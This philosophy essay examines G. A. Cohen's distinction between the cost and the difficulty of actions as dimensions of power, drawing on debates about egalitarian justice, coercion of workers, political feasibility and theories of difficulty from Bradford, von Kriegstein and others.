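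Cohen imagines a man whose legs are paralysed, so he needs an expensive wheelchair. The man can move his arms easily, and better than most people, but afterwards he suffers severe muscle pain, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Moving his arms is very costly for him but not at all difficult. Cohen adds that the man is psychologically robust, so dread of the pain does not make it hard for him to start.

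Egalitarians would want to give the man with paralysed legs a wheelchair before asking how unhappy he was without one, which is a problem for equality of welfare. Cohen compares him with Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is happy by any standard and needs very little to be happy. If egalitarians cared only about welfare, or about opportunities for welfare, they would have no reason to give Tim a wheelchair. Cohen allows that other people's needs might come first if Tim lived among able-bodied people whose misery could be cured, but he denies that Tim's happiness is enough to rule out Tim's claim to a wheelchair.

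A welfare egalitarian might answer that disabled people are usually less happy than others, and that checking each case would be impossible or too expensive. Cohen finds this unpersuasive because it would explain a policy of not checking, but not why we should still want to help Tim when we already know he is happy.

The man's painful arms are the problem for equality of resources. Cohen is sure that egalitarians would want to supply the medicine, even if it cost as much as the wheelchair. But they could not justify this by saying that the man has a below-average capacity to move his arms, because his capacity is above average. They would give him the medicine because of the pain, which is a disadvantage in welfare rather than resources. Cohen concludes that egalitarians care about both kinds of disadvantage, provided that people are not responsible for the disadvantages they suffer.

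In Cohen's example, the man feels pain only after he moves. Robeyns's summary has him in deep pain while he moves. This makes little difference to whether he deserves help, but it affects the distinction between cost and difficulty, because pain during a movement can interfere with it and make it difficult as well as costly. Cohen discusses this more ordinary situation separately, using arthritis as his example, and says it would be incoherent for an egalitarian to compensate people for the difficulty of moving but not for the pain. He says something similar about poor people in Britain who are cold in winter. The cold may stop them from doing things, but part of the reason for helping with their electricity bills is that being cold is unpleasant.

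One objection is that the man lacks the capacity to move his arms without pain, so equality of resources can justify the medicine after all. Cohen does not deny that the man lacks this capacity, and is even willing to say that the lack of it is the reason for compensating him. But he answers that we have to mention pain to say which capacity is missing, so anyone who defends the medicine this way is appealing to the man's welfare and describing it in terms of resources.

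The answer also applies to the debate about power. We can redescribe any cost as an inability to act without incurring it. The poor man in the airport example cannot pay for the taxi and keep his ten pounds, and the person with the secret cannot tell it and keep his reputation. We can redescribe difficulty in the same way, since the cyclist cannot get his friend to Heathrow without pedalling. These descriptions are all true, but the cases still differ, because to say what each person is unable to do, we have to mention either something he would lose or the effort the action takes.

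Clayton defends Dworkin differently, arguing that the man with painful arms is a problem for equality of resources only if resources are capacities to do things. Dworkin's test could apply to anything other people have that the man would regard as beneficial, and he would prefer to have arms that did not hurt. Cohen would presumably reply that this brings welfare back in. Clayton persuasively answers that the test depends on what each person values in his own life, not on how much welfare he has. He imagines Michael, who comes to prefer cricket to football and has less welfare because cricket is more expensive. Michael is still glad of the change and thinks his life is now more successful than that of David, who still plays football. Equality of welfare would compensate Michael, but Dworkin's test would not, because Michael does not want to change places with David.

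Clayton's proposal may well rescue equality of resources, but it does not show that the man finds it difficult to move his arms, or that cost and difficulty are the same. Under the proposal, pain-free arms are a resource even for someone who can already move his arms better than most people, so "resource" now covers freedom from pain as well as the capacity to act.

Cohen's view of this example conflicts with his earlier position. In 1978, he held that how able a person is to do something depends on its cost as well as its difficulty. By that standard, the pain makes the man less able to move his arms. In 1989, however, Cohen says that the man is no less able to move his arms than most people are, although it costs him much more.

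The two statements are consistent if Cohen uses "able" more narrowly in 1989, to refer to physical capacity alone. He probably does, since he is contrasting the man's capacity with his welfare and says that the man's capacity is better than most people's in the sense relevant to that contrast. The man would then have an excellent physical capacity to move his arms, but less power to move them, in the broader 1978 sense, than someone with equally good arms and no pain.

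One could instead take the 1989 remark at face value and conclude that cost affects whether an action is worth doing, but not how able a person is to do it. Cohen would then have to give up the claim that he would have more power to get his friend to the airport if he were rich. Goldman would have to give up much more, because his measure of power depends on cost. The campaigning senator would still have less power than his well-connected colleague, because that comparison does not depend on a difference in cost.

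## Whether a high enough cost takes a power away

On the view that Goldman and Cohen share, a threat to beat you for going out tonight makes you less able to go out, but not unable, whereas a locked door makes you unable. You may well stay home in either case. But if you were brave enough to defy the threat, you would succeed in going out and be beaten afterwards, while no amount of courage would get you through the locked door.

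A threat can keep people at home even when it is a bluff. Cohen imagines a man in a windowless room who wrongly believes that the door is locked. Cohen thinks the man is able to leave, though unlikely to try. Goldman prefers to say that the man lacks the power to leave, but recognises a sense of "power" that does not depend on what people know. In that sense, someone who stays in because of a bluff has as much power to go out as ever, since she would suffer no penalty for doing so. A penalty she would actually suffer reduces her power, but the threat itself does not.

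The effect of a heavier penalty is less clear. Goldman's inverse rule suggests that her power shrinks as the penalty grows but never quite disappears. One could also hold that no penalty affects her power, because she can always go out and suffer it. Or one could hold that a heavy enough penalty removes the option, just as a lock does.

### Threats, offers and combinations

The view that penalties leave a person's options intact comes from theories of freedom. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, starts from Thomas Hobbes's definition of liberty as the absence of external obstacles to motion. Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed versions of this definition in which a person's degree of freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents them from making. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's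 *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes negative liberty as a matter of how many doors are open to a person, and a threat does not reduce that number.

Freedom in this sense differs from power, because gravity takes away your power to jump over a house without making you unfree to do it. But the same reasoning applies to power. If the prospect of a beating doesn't stop you from going out, it is natural to conclude that you are as able to go out as before and just like the idea less.

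Steiner's best argument for this compares threats with offers. Suppose a bully will take £1,000 from you if you go out. Suppose instead that a friend will give you £1,000 if you stay in. In both cases, going out leaves you £1,000 worse off than staying in would. Hardly anyone would say the friend's offer makes you less free to go out, so Steiner concludes that the bully's threat doesn't either. Both change how attractive going out is compared with staying in.

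Baldwin's *Power and Social Exchange*, though not about freedom, similarly says that people influence others by changing the opportunity costs of complying or refusing. Very few professors would agree to work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, and very few would refuse a million dollars an hour. Baldwin therefore objects to describing people as simply willing or unwilling without specifying a price. The higher wage makes the professors more willing to assemble cars, but not more skilled at it.

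The comparison with offers is a serious problem for Goldman if cost means opportunity cost. Anyone who turns down £1,000 gives up £1,000, so by the inverse rule the friend's offer does reduce your power to go out. By the same rule, making a person's alternatives worse would increase their power. If an arsonist sets fire to a house, jumping from an upstairs window becomes the best thing the occupants can do, and they give up nothing worth having by jumping. But the fire only gives them an excellent reason to jump, and does not increase their power to do it.

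Goldman and Cohen could avoid these results by measuring a sacrifice against how well off the agent would ordinarily be, without the threat, the offer or the fire. By that standard, the bully imposes a cost on going out but the friend does not, and the cost of jumping from the window is a broken leg whether or not the house is burning. The standard could not depend on what the agent has come to expect. Baldwin notes that hostages in a hijacking have time to get used to the probability that they will die, and that some thank their captors for letting them live. If expectations set the standard, being killed for disobeying would be no sacrifice for hostages who already expected to die, so they would gain the power to disobey by giving up hope.

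Carter accepts that threats leave a person free to do each action she could do before, but adds that they can remove combinations of actions. Suppose you can go out tonight or stay in, and tomorrow you can buy a coat with your last £50 or not, which gives you four combinations. Now suppose the bully will take the £50 if you go out. You can no longer both go out and buy the coat, so three combinations remain. If he locks you in for the night instead, two remain. The threat therefore reduces your overall freedom, though by less than the lock does, and you are still free to go out.

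This explains much of the appeal of Goldman's theory. A poor man and a rich man can both pay ten pounds for a friend's taxi, but only the rich man can do so and still buy dinner. Heavier penalties also tend to remove more combinations of actions. A fine rules out a few purchases, a prison sentence years of activity, and death everything the person would have done later.

Pain is harder for Carter to account for. If going out were punished by an hour of agony that did not interfere with anything you could do later, you could still perform every combination of movements you could perform before. You would lose only the ability to go out without the agony, and we cannot explain why that matters without mentioning how the agony feels. On Carter's view, a milder punishment that kept you from buying a coat would reduce your freedom more. Anyone who thinks that severe pain on the stairs leaves a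 woman with less power to get upstairs has a reason to prefer Goldman's view, which counts the pain directly.

### Feasibility and undue costs

Political philosophers who write about feasibility often treat cost as a limit on what can be done. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood describes a family of cost-based accounts, which he attributes to Juha Räikkä, Allen Buchanan and David Miller. On these accounts, something is feasible if it can be achieved without undue costs. Other accounts define feasibility by what is possible or by the chance of success.

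The cost-based accounts fit how people make plans. Suppose a city could house everyone who sleeps on its streets only by closing its hospitals. A councillor who understood the city's legal authority and finances could still say "we can't do that", meaning that the council should look for another plan. For her purposes, money the city could not decently take from the hospitals is little different from money it does not have.

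But this practical similarity does not show that the council lacks the power to close the hospitals. Southwood thinks that all the main existing accounts of feasibility fail, including those based on cost. In his view, we call actions feasible or infeasible to settle which ones are worth deliberating about, whereas reasons help us choose between options once we are deliberating. A high cost looks like a reason. Southwood says that a person might appropriately deliberate about giving all her money to Oxfam. Most people would find the cost enormous, but she needs to weigh that cost in deciding, and she could not do so if it had already removed the option.

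A more direct objection to applying a threshold to power is that some people have chosen to be burned at the stake when they could have saved themselves by recanting. They refused, and not by luck, so they were able to refuse. If death does not take away the power to do something, it is hard to think of a cost that would. Cohen holds that costly actions approach the unbearable, not the impossible, and people do sometimes choose what most of us could not bear. A defender of cost-based feasibility might reply that people occasionally do infeasible things, and Southwood lists whether that is possible among the matters in dispute. This reply fails for power, because doing something on purpose and reliably is the best proof of being able to do it.

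### Workers who would starve

Cohen does not always keep to this view when he discusses workers. According to Cohen, Marx's proletarian has the right to refuse every capitalist but lacks the matching power, because he would starve. Yet Cohen also says that, except in extreme cases, the power to withhold labour is a matter of degree. If starvation is a cost, we would expect him to say that the proletarian has very little power to refuse every capitalist, rather than none.

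The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, since starvation could be one of the extreme cases. A rising cost would then reduce a power gradually and abolish it once the cost became extreme. But Cohen gives no reason for this sudden change, and the people who went to the stake are evidence against it. Calling death an infinite cost would not explain the change, because some people would rather die than betray a friend, and for them at least the cost of death is not infinite.

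A better way to reconcile the claims is to say that the proletarian lacks the power to live without working for anyone. He can refuse to work for anyone, but he cannot refuse and live, and death would defeat the purpose of refusing, just as it would defeat the purpose of a holiday. This resembles Carter's point about combinations, and it fits how Cohen later wrote about the subject. On Work's page on his 1995 book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* reproduces a passage in which he says that everyone is entitled to work for no one, but people differ in how far they have the matching power: "Some can live without subordinating themselves, but most cannot."

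This reading faces an objection, because we can redescribe the poor man's sacrifice of ten pounds as an inability in the same way. Cohen needs a further reason to say that starvation makes the worker's right ineffective, while the loss of ten pounds only makes the poor man less able to pay for the taxi. The obvious reason is that a right to refuse is nearly worthless to someone who will die if he uses it. But that is a judgement about what makes a right worth having, and it still leaves the worker with some power to refuse, though very little.

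### Acting together and getting out

Cohen, writing in the 1970s, thinks that Marx's description, if it was ever true, no longer fits the workers of liberal capitalist countries, because they can strike. Strikers withhold their labour from one capitalist without offering it to another, and workers who can do that are not effectively the property of the capitalist class. Cohen grants that each worker must still work for some capitalist in the end, but workers have a good deal of say over the terms through their unions.

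In the strike example, it matters whether we measure the power of one worker or of the group. Suppose a factory employs 500 people. If one stays at home for a week to demand higher wages, the employer replaces him and he achieves nothing. If all 500 stay at home, each loses a week's pay and the employer loses a week's output. Each may give up less than the lone worker did, yet together they have a real chance of winning the rise. On a power schedule, the group can achieve more than the lone worker at every level of sacrifice per person.

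People who would succeed by acting together may still lack the collective power to do so. Cohen quotes Goldman's example of slaves who would overthrow their masters if they all rose at once. Even if they all know they would succeed, they may have little collective power, because none of them is confident enough that the others would join in. The cost of rebelling depends on how many others rebel, and a slave who rises alone will probably be killed. Trust among the members of a group therefore reduces the cost for each of them, which is why Cohen regards solidarity as an important virtue in a revolutionary struggle.

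Cohen applies his distinction between cost and difficulty consistently when he asks whether British workers could overthrow capitalism. A large and immediate fall in living standards would be a cost of revolution, and persuading part of the middle classes to withdraw their support for capitalism would be a difficulty. Both bear on how much power the workers have, so he says the answer is probably a qualified yes. He adds that a severe crisis can make the dangers of revolution tolerable by comparison. As with the burning house, the crisis gives workers a better reason to act, but worse present lives do not in themselves increase their power to revolt.

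Cohen thinks the claim that any worker can become a boss is probably false of workers in general but true of some, who could do it at considerable cost, with great difficulty, or both. Someone may be able to become an employer even if it would be extremely hard for her, and Cohen observes that defenders of capitalism rarely emphasise this. If a very high cost took a power away, he could not say that workers facing such a cost are able to become employers.

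Some workers can become capitalists, but the whole class may be unable to. If every worker became a capitalist, nobody would be left to employ, so the class cannot escape in this way without ending capitalism. *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism* recounts his later parable of ten people in a cave with a single key. Once anyone has used the key to leave, the door locks forever. Each of the ten is free to leave, but the ten together are not. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, Cohen (1985) argued against George Brenkert that each worker is free to leave the proletariat, because there are more routes out than workers trying to take them.

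This argument depends on how many workers try to leave. A route that is open because few people want it might close if many did, just as any one depositor can empty her account at a bank that could not pay all its depositors at once. So each worker's power to leave is real but insecure. The argument also leaves out what a worker must give up to leave. She may have the power to leave by putting her savings into a corner shop and working there eighty hours a week, and still have good reason to complain about having to leave that way.

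### Being forced

The dispute with Brenkert concerned *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom*, Cohen's 1983 paper on whether workers are forced to sell their labour power. Ehring (2020), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, explains that Cohen found the claim ambiguous and gave compatible arguments for both sides. Many workers could individually leave the proletariat, but they could not all do so.

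Cohen argued there that a person can be forced to do something even if she has alternatives, as long as none of them is reasonable or acceptable. On this view, a person must be able to do whatever she is forced to do, so nobody can be forced to jump over a house. *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism* notes that Cohen approvingly cited Marx's remark that a worker is forced to sell his labour power for exactly as long as he is free to sell it.

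The threshold is better used to decide whether someone is forced than whether he has a power. A worker with no savings and no acceptable alternative is forced to take a job, but he still has the power to refuse it, at a terrible cost. The degree of his power depends on how high that cost is, while whether he is forced depends on whether it is too high to accept. The two can vary separately, since the fire forces the occupants of the burning house to jump without changing how able they are to do it. If Cohen had drawn this distinction in 1978, he could have said that Marx's proletarian was forced to work for some capitalist without adding that he lacked the power to refuse.

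Anyone who uses the threshold still has to say who sets it. If it depends on what each agent finds acceptable, a man who would rather die than lose face is not forced to hand over his wallet at gunpoint, and a miser might be forced to take any job that saved him from spending. If it depends on what a reasonable person would accept, two people in the same situation will get the same answer, but we need a theory of what is reasonable, and that theory would have to include what is at stake. It would be unreasonable to expect someone to run into a burning house for a hat, and less unreasonable if her child were inside. This would be a bizarre standard for what people can do, because whether she had the power to run through the flames would depend on whether her child was in the house.

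Some philosophers also think that whether a person is forced depends on other people's rights. Cohen mentions Robert Nozick's view that even the most wretched proletarian need not be forced to work for a capitalist, because people who limit my options by acting within their rights do not make my choice involuntary. Baldwin points out that "your money or your life" describes the position of both a robber's victim and a patient who will die within a year unless he pays for an expensive operation. If the surgeon is within her rights to charge, Nozick's standard counts only the robber's victim as forced.

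That difference may matter a great deal when we decide whom to blame, but it should not affect how much power the patient and the victim have to keep their money. Cohen wanted to describe an economy by powers that might have legal or moral support but had no legal or moral content. If a worker had the power to refuse a job only when he could reasonably be asked to bear the cost of refusing, we would need a moral theory to say what powers he had. Measuring his power by degrees also requires us to judge how much he would lose, but not whether anyone had the right to make him lose it.

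## What makes an action difficult

Cohen stipulates that an action's difficulty is how much it demands of the agent, and he usually has energy in mind. He gives no full analysis, and we can't tell from his definition whether playing a sonata from memory is more difficult than carrying a piano upstairs, or whether winning a lottery is difficult at all. Most philosophers who have since written about difficulty wanted to explain something else, such as why some achievements are greater than others, or when people deserve less blame for failing to do their duty. They have proposed that an action is difficult because it requires effort, because it requires skill, or because people who try it will probably fail.

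### Effort, skill and chance

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) contains the most detailed account of difficulty based on effort. As von Kriegstein (2019) explains it in *On Being Difficult*, Bradford holds that an activity is difficult if and only if it requires intense effort, and is more difficult the more such effort it requires. She also holds that nothing is difficult in itself, only for some agent or class of agents. Climbing Everest may be difficult for any human, but we can imagine aliens who would find it easy. Features such as weight and complexity can make an activity difficult, but Bradford thinks they do so only by making it require effort. Speaking one's native language is very complex but effortless, and therefore not difficult.

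Bradford leaves open what effort is. Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, analyses physical effort in terms of force, and Dunkle (2025), in *Difficulty, effort, and ability*, reconstructs the resulting measure of difficulty as a ratio:

> difficulty of an effort = resistance the agent overcomes / greatest force the agent could exert

Lifting a 40-kilogram sack has a difficulty of 0.5 for someone who can lift at most 80 kilograms, and 0.8 for someone who can lift at most 50.

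Alex Guerrero thinks that some actions are difficult because they require skill, whether or not they require effort. Dunkle defends a broader version, on which an action is more difficult the higher the level of ability an agent needs to do it. Following Jaster, Dunkle measures a person's level of ability by how often she would succeed across the relevant situations if she intended to. A beginner might succeed at a difficult action by luck, so Dunkle sets the required level at that of the least able people who succeed both in the situation in question and in most of the easier ones.

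Von Kriegstein proposes that an activity is difficult to the degree that an adult of average capabilities would be likely to fail at it. He means this to supplement Bradford's account, since he thinks "difficult" has more than one sense.

### Four cases

Suppose a woman buys one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. Picking the winning ticket takes no more effort or skill than picking any other, but her chance of picking it is only one in a million. If a low chance of success is enough to make an action difficult, picking the winner is extremely difficult. Bradford thinks people who call it difficult mean only that it is unlikely. Von Kriegstein replies that one could equally claim people who call heavy groceries difficult to carry mean only that carrying them takes effort. He is willing to call winning the lottery difficult, but he adds that winners have still achieved nothing, because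 their success is not to their credit.

Guerrero holds that a low chance of success makes an action difficult only when it results from the agent's own limitations. A fairly good hacker who tries to rig the draw will probably fail because he is not good enough, so rigging it is difficult for him. The ticket buyer's poor chances have nothing to do with her skills. Von Kriegstein finds this puzzling, because her chances would be excellent if she were skilled at predicting the future. But lacking that skill makes picking the winner on purpose impossible for her, not merely difficult. Cohen would presumably agree that she lacks the power to pick the winner, since he does not count flukes. The lottery example therefore counts against treating a low chance of success as sufficient for difficulty. The accounts based on effort and skill both avoid this problem.

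The best case for the effort account is a removal man who carries heavy boxes down four flights of stairs. He never drops one and needs no special skill, but each box takes most of his strength, so the work is difficult for him even though he is practically certain to succeed. Von Kriegstein says the work is not difficult in his own sense of the word, though he does not think it a mistake to call it difficult in another. Von Kriegstein's sense leaves out something important for comparing people's power, because a colleague who was twice as strong would have more power to carry the same boxes, although neither man would fail.

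One could still try to explain this by the chance of success, by limiting how hard the men try. Von Kriegstein finds in Guerrero's work a hint of the idea that an action is difficult if success is unlikely without great effort or great skill. If both men used only half their strength, the stronger one might still get the boxes downstairs and the weaker one would not. This comparison is useful and resembles Harsanyi's power schedule, with effort in place of cost. But it gives the chance of success at each level of effort, so it still relies on effort.

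Experts who do difficult things with ease raise a different problem. Bradford's example is the violinist Jascha Heifetz playing Paganini's caprices effortlessly. On her account, the music is not difficult for Heifetz, so playing it is not an achievement for him. Von Kriegstein finds this implausible. He thinks the size of an achievement depends partly on how difficult the thing is for people in general. Otherwise, Lionel Messi's goals would be no more difficult than those of a recreational footballer who tries just as hard.

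Power depends on how difficult the piece is for the person playing it, even if von Kriegstein is right about achievement. If the study were as difficult for the pianist as for a student who gets through it one time in five, her training would not have increased her power to play it. The study requires the same skill of both players, so the skill required cannot be the whole measure of difficulty. We also need to know how much skill each player has, just as Massin's account includes the lifter's strength as well as the weight.

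One action can be more difficult than another without taking more effort. The pianist's less gifted colleagues concentrate as hard as they can on both the study and a slightly simpler piece. The study is more difficult for them, and they make more mistakes in it, but it does not take more effort. Von Kriegstein makes a similar point about Olympic diving, where the more difficult dives do not always take more physical effort. Most spectators could not perform most of the dives however hard they tried, yet some dives are further beyond their ability than others.

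In a manuscript called *Difficulty*, Hendrickx (2025) tries to explain all these cases in terms of one kind of mental demand. Psychologists distinguish automatic processes, such as recognising a friend's face, from the slower, more deliberate processes of *cognitive control*, for which everyone has limited capacity. Hendrickx proposes that a task is difficult for someone in proportion to the share of this capacity she would need to succeed. This explains why practice makes things easier. A child works out 5 + 3 by counting on her fingers, whereas an adult remembers the answer, and a trained pianist no longer has to think about where her fingers go.

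The proposal works less well for the removal man. Hendrickx argues that heavy lifting is difficult because of the self-control it takes, and that a pill that doubled a weightlifter's strength would make the lift easy, even though it would take as much force as before. But the force account explains this more simply, since the lift now takes half the share of his strength that it did before. A weight can also be too heavy for someone with self-control to spare. Hendrickx's account therefore seems to need physical factors, which he allows a sceptic could add.

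A long series of simple tasks, such as stamping ten thousand envelopes by hand, may take a lot of effort without being difficult. Von Kriegstein quotes Douglas Portmore's similar example of doing a set of very simple sums on paper instead of with a calculator. Portmore thinks this takes more effort but is only more tedious, not more difficult. Bradford can agree, because she counts only effort above a certain intensity towards difficulty. Dunkle suggests that difficulty is more like a rate than a total, since otherwise a series of easy actions would become difficult just by being long. Typing out a manuscript also seems more difficult when there is less time to do it.

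When we compare power, we should count the total demand on the agent as well as its intensity. People may well use the word "difficult" for intensity alone, but that usage does not suit Cohen's purpose. The senator who has to pull many strings to pass his bill may only need to make several hundred easy telephone calls. If we went by how demanding each call was, his bill would be no more difficult to pass than that of his colleague who makes three. Similarly, an office with a franking machine has more power to send out ten thousand letters than an office that stamps them by hand.

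If difficulty means a low chance of success, how difficult the stamping is depends on whether the clerk can correct her mistakes. Suppose she has a 0.9999 chance of stamping any given envelope properly, and that mistakes are independent. Her chance of stamping all ten thousand without a mistake is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. But if she can restamp any envelope she gets wrong, she is almost certain to finish, with about the same amount of work.

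None of the three accounts handles all four cases well. To measure power, it seems best to keep Cohen's idea of a demand on the agent, but to include skill as well as energy and compare the demand with the skill and energy the agent has. An agent can then also have less power because it is more likely to fail. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox, 2023) describes abilities as more or less *fallible*, depending on how liable they are to fail. The student's ability to play the study is very fallible. The removal man finds carrying boxes difficult, but his ability to do it is hardly fallible at all.

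Pain makes cost and difficulty harder to separate. Dunkle says that raising an arm is difficult for Arthur, an imagined man whose arthritic shoulder hurts as he raises it. On the ability account, it is difficult because raising an arm through pain takes more ability. That explanation doesn't apply to Cohen's man with painful arms, who hurts only afterwards, so on this account Cohen can still say that the man's movements are costly but not difficult. But Dunkle also thinks that intense pain makes an action difficult even for someone unusually good at bearing it, whereas Cohen would more naturally call that pain a cost.

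### Two tests of feasibility

Political philosophers also use the chance of success to judge whether a reform is feasible. In 2012, Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith proposed two tests, which Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes in full. In the tests, X and Y are agents, φ is an action, O, O₁ and O₂ are outcomes, and Z is the set of circumstances:

Under the *yes-or-no test*, X can feasibly φ to bring about O in Z only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint. Under the *scalar test*, X's bringing about O₁ is more feasible than Y's bringing about O₂ when, given the soft constraints, X would be more likely to bring about O₁ by trying than Y would be to bring about O₂ by trying.

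Nobody anywhere can break hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, make success less likely, but people can overcome them. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, illustrates both with trade unions. It is mathematically impossible for strikers to win every worker in the country a wage above the national average. Organisers can recruit workers in a highly individualistic country, but they are less likely to succeed there than in a country with a tradition of solidarity.

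The scalar test does not measure difficulty in Cohen's sense. Both removal men would certainly succeed if they tried, so carrying the boxes is equally feasible for them. The test also leaves out cost. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, imagines a US senator who would probably lose her seat if she voted for a healthcare bill, and says this risk is irrelevant to what is feasible for her. Effort and sacrifice affect scalar feasibility only if they make an attempt less likely to succeed.

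Silva defends the two tests against four objections: that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false, that the yes-or-no test ignores whether the agent acts intentionally, that feasibility over time is incoherent, and that we know too little about the future to judge it. The lottery illustrates the second objection. The woman passes the yes-or-no test because no law of nature stops her from picking the winning ticket, but she cannot pick it on purpose.

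Gilabert uses a similar example to argue that such slim possibilities matter. A psychopath threatens to kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first try. You have one chance in 52, and it would be odd to say that you are able to draw the jack, but you clearly ought to pick a card. Gilabert also opposes setting a minimum probability above which everything counts as feasible. Strikers deciding whether to demand a pay rise of 10 or 20 per cent need to know which they are more likely to win, even if both probabilities are above the minimum.

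Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, presses the objection about constraints, arguing that money and institutions may be malleable but there are hard limits to how much of them we can obtain. Wiens also thinks the yes-or-no test is too permissive to match ordinary speech. When the Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan said that starting a continental free-trade regime in 2017 was not feasible, he did not mean that it would break the laws of logic or physics. Wiens proposes instead that people can feasibly bring something about only if they could do it with the resources they have or could get by converting or investing what they have. These resources include motivation, which the two tests set aside by assuming that the agent tries.

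Silva replies that some financial limits are hard and others soft. No one could carry out a plan that needed infinite money. But the United States already has the resources for a fairer health system, and the obstacles are a political culture and interests that people could change by persuasion and bargaining. Silva adds that we should look at the resources of a particular agent, not those of the whole world. Congress and the president need far less time and money to change the health system than a group of volunteers with day jobs would.

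Hamlin and Wiens both point out that people may be able to do each of several things but not all of them together. Silva answers that we can determine whether someone can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without asking whether she could also cook all her other favourite dishes. We can consider combinations later, when we decide what she should do. This seems right for the power to do a particular thing.

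However, Silva's defence brings the tests closer to Wiens's view. If we use only hard constraints, a man with no money passes the yes-or-no test for paying a taxi driver, because paying would break no law of nature. Silva avoids this by asking what an agent can do with its "current (or attainable) resource stock". But the man might be able to get ten pounds by next week and still be unable to pay the driver tonight, so we need to separate current resources from attainable ones when measuring power. Silva also concedes that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith need an analysis of ability, which they do not supply.

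### How means affect difficulty and cost

Resources can reduce difficulty, cost or both. In Cohen's airport example, a helicopter would make the journey less difficult, assuming he could fly it, and being rich would make the taxi less costly.

| How Cohen gets his friend to the airport | Difficulty | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| By bicycle, which he enjoys | High | None |
| By taxi, if he is poor | Low | High |
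| By taxi, if he is rich | Low | Low |
| By helicopter, with the fuel already paid for | Low | Low |

The table lists handing over money as easy and does not count it as a demand on the payer's means. Money can still reduce difficulty indirectly, since a rich man could hire a helicopter.

The difficulty of bringing something about depends on how one does it. Hendrickx imagines a man who picks up a glass with his feet and complains that picking up a glass is difficult. Hendrickx holds that a task is only as difficult as the least demanding method available to the agent, which for this man is using his hands. But cost makes this rule harder to apply. When Cohen is poor, he can get his friend to the airport easily by taxi or for free by bicycle, but he has no method that is both easy and free. We therefore have to assess difficulty and cost for the same method. If we took the difficulty from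 the taxi and the cost from the bicycle, we would wrongly conclude that he could do it with neither effort nor sacrifice.

Von Kriegstein says that talents help people do more difficult things, whereas external resources such as wealth make things less difficult to do. This lets him avoid saying that a rich child does something difficult by buying a car that the average person could not afford. The distinction matters for judging how much credit someone deserves, but it matters less for power in Cohen's sense, which includes whatever makes a person able to act. For example, stronger legs and a lighter bicycle both make it easier to reach the airport.

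### Present power and the power to acquire more

People can often acquire means they lack, but being able to acquire a power is different from having it. Silva repeats Lawford-Smith's example of someone who knows no Portuguese. This person cannot speak it fluently today, but she has the power to start studying now and may have the power to speak it in a few years. Braybrooke drew the same distinction when he denied that the young Nixon already had the power to nominate a Chief Justice.

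Gilabert uses this distinction in what he calls a *dynamic* approach to justice. If hard constraints prevent us from doing what a principle requires, we have no duty to do it. But if only soft constraints prevent us, we may have "dynamic duties" to increase our ability to do it in future. Hamlin gives the example of a disease for which there is no vaccine. Nobody can eradicate it yet, but that may be a good reason to pay for research.

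Suppose a union has no strike fund, so its members could not hold out for the month it would take to win. They lack the power to win this year, but they could acquire it by paying into a fund for two years. The contributions would be a cost of acquiring the power, and persuading everyone to contribute would be a difficulty. Once the fund existed, striking would cost each member less. But while they were building it, members would have less to spend on other things, an example of what Wiens calls the opportunity cost of converting resources.

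The difficulty of acquiring a power can be very different from the difficulty of using it. A pianist may need years of practice before she can play an étude, but then play it with little effort. A removal man may need only a morning to learn how to carry heavy boxes, but carrying them still takes effort.

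## Unwillingness and actions that are hard to bring oneself to do

Cohen's man with painful arms can move them easily, but they hurt afterwards, so he sometimes coolly decides not to move them when other people would move theirs. In a footnote to the 1989 article, Cohen contrasts him with a man who is otherwise similar but cannot face the thought of the pain. Cohen says this man might find it difficult to move his arms, for a psychological reason.

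Suppose each man has a cup of tea in front of him. Drinking it would take the same small movement and cause the same pain later for both men, and neither drinks it. The cool man has decided that the tea isn't worth the pain. The frightened man may have decided that it is well worth the pain and told himself several times to reach for the cup, but still not have done so.

We might say of either man that he won't drink his tea, but only the cool man is unwilling. He doesn't try, although he would succeed if he did. Unwillingness of this kind is not a lack of power. Suppose two neighbours have similar cars and a free evening, and neither minds driving. A stranger asks each of them for a lift to the station, and one agrees while the other just says no. The neighbour who refuses is as able to drive the stranger there as the one who agrees. Otherwise he could lose the power just by deciding to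 refuse, and regain it by changing his mind.

Unwillingness may still be a sign of something that reduces power. The cool man is unwilling because of the pain, and the pain makes him less able to drink his tea, in Cohen's broad sense of "able", even when he decides to put up with it. The frightened man also has to make the effort of bringing himself to act. This psychological effort could be a cost, a form of difficulty, or a separate dimension of power.

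### Whether only cost counts

Moral philosophers ask a similar question about how much morality can demand of people. They usually measure how demanding a moral requirement is by how much welfare people lose by complying with it. McElwee (2022), in *Cost and psychological difficulty*, argues that psychological difficulty also makes a requirement more demanding, and that its importance isn't just a matter of lost welfare. He thinks this difficulty explains why we find it permissible to favour ourselves over others, our loved ones over strangers, and our short-term good over our long-term good.

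We need examples in which the cost stays the same or disappears to see whether cost could explain these judgements instead. Suppose two people can each save a stranger's hand by losing a finger under anaesthetic. One only has to keep still while a machine removes it, but the other has to cut it off herself. Both lose a finger, but cutting it off is much harder to bring oneself to do. Or suppose a dying man can leave his savings to his daughter, who is already well off, or to a hospital that treats strangers. He won't live to spend the money, so either choice costs him little, but he may hardly be able to bring himself to leave his daughter out.

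The preference for the short term gives the clearest example. A man who keeps putting off a visit to the dentist would suffer less over his whole life if he went. The visit therefore has no overall welfare cost, yet many people find it hard to go, and we tend to judge them leniently for putting it off. This would be difficult to explain if only welfare costs mattered.

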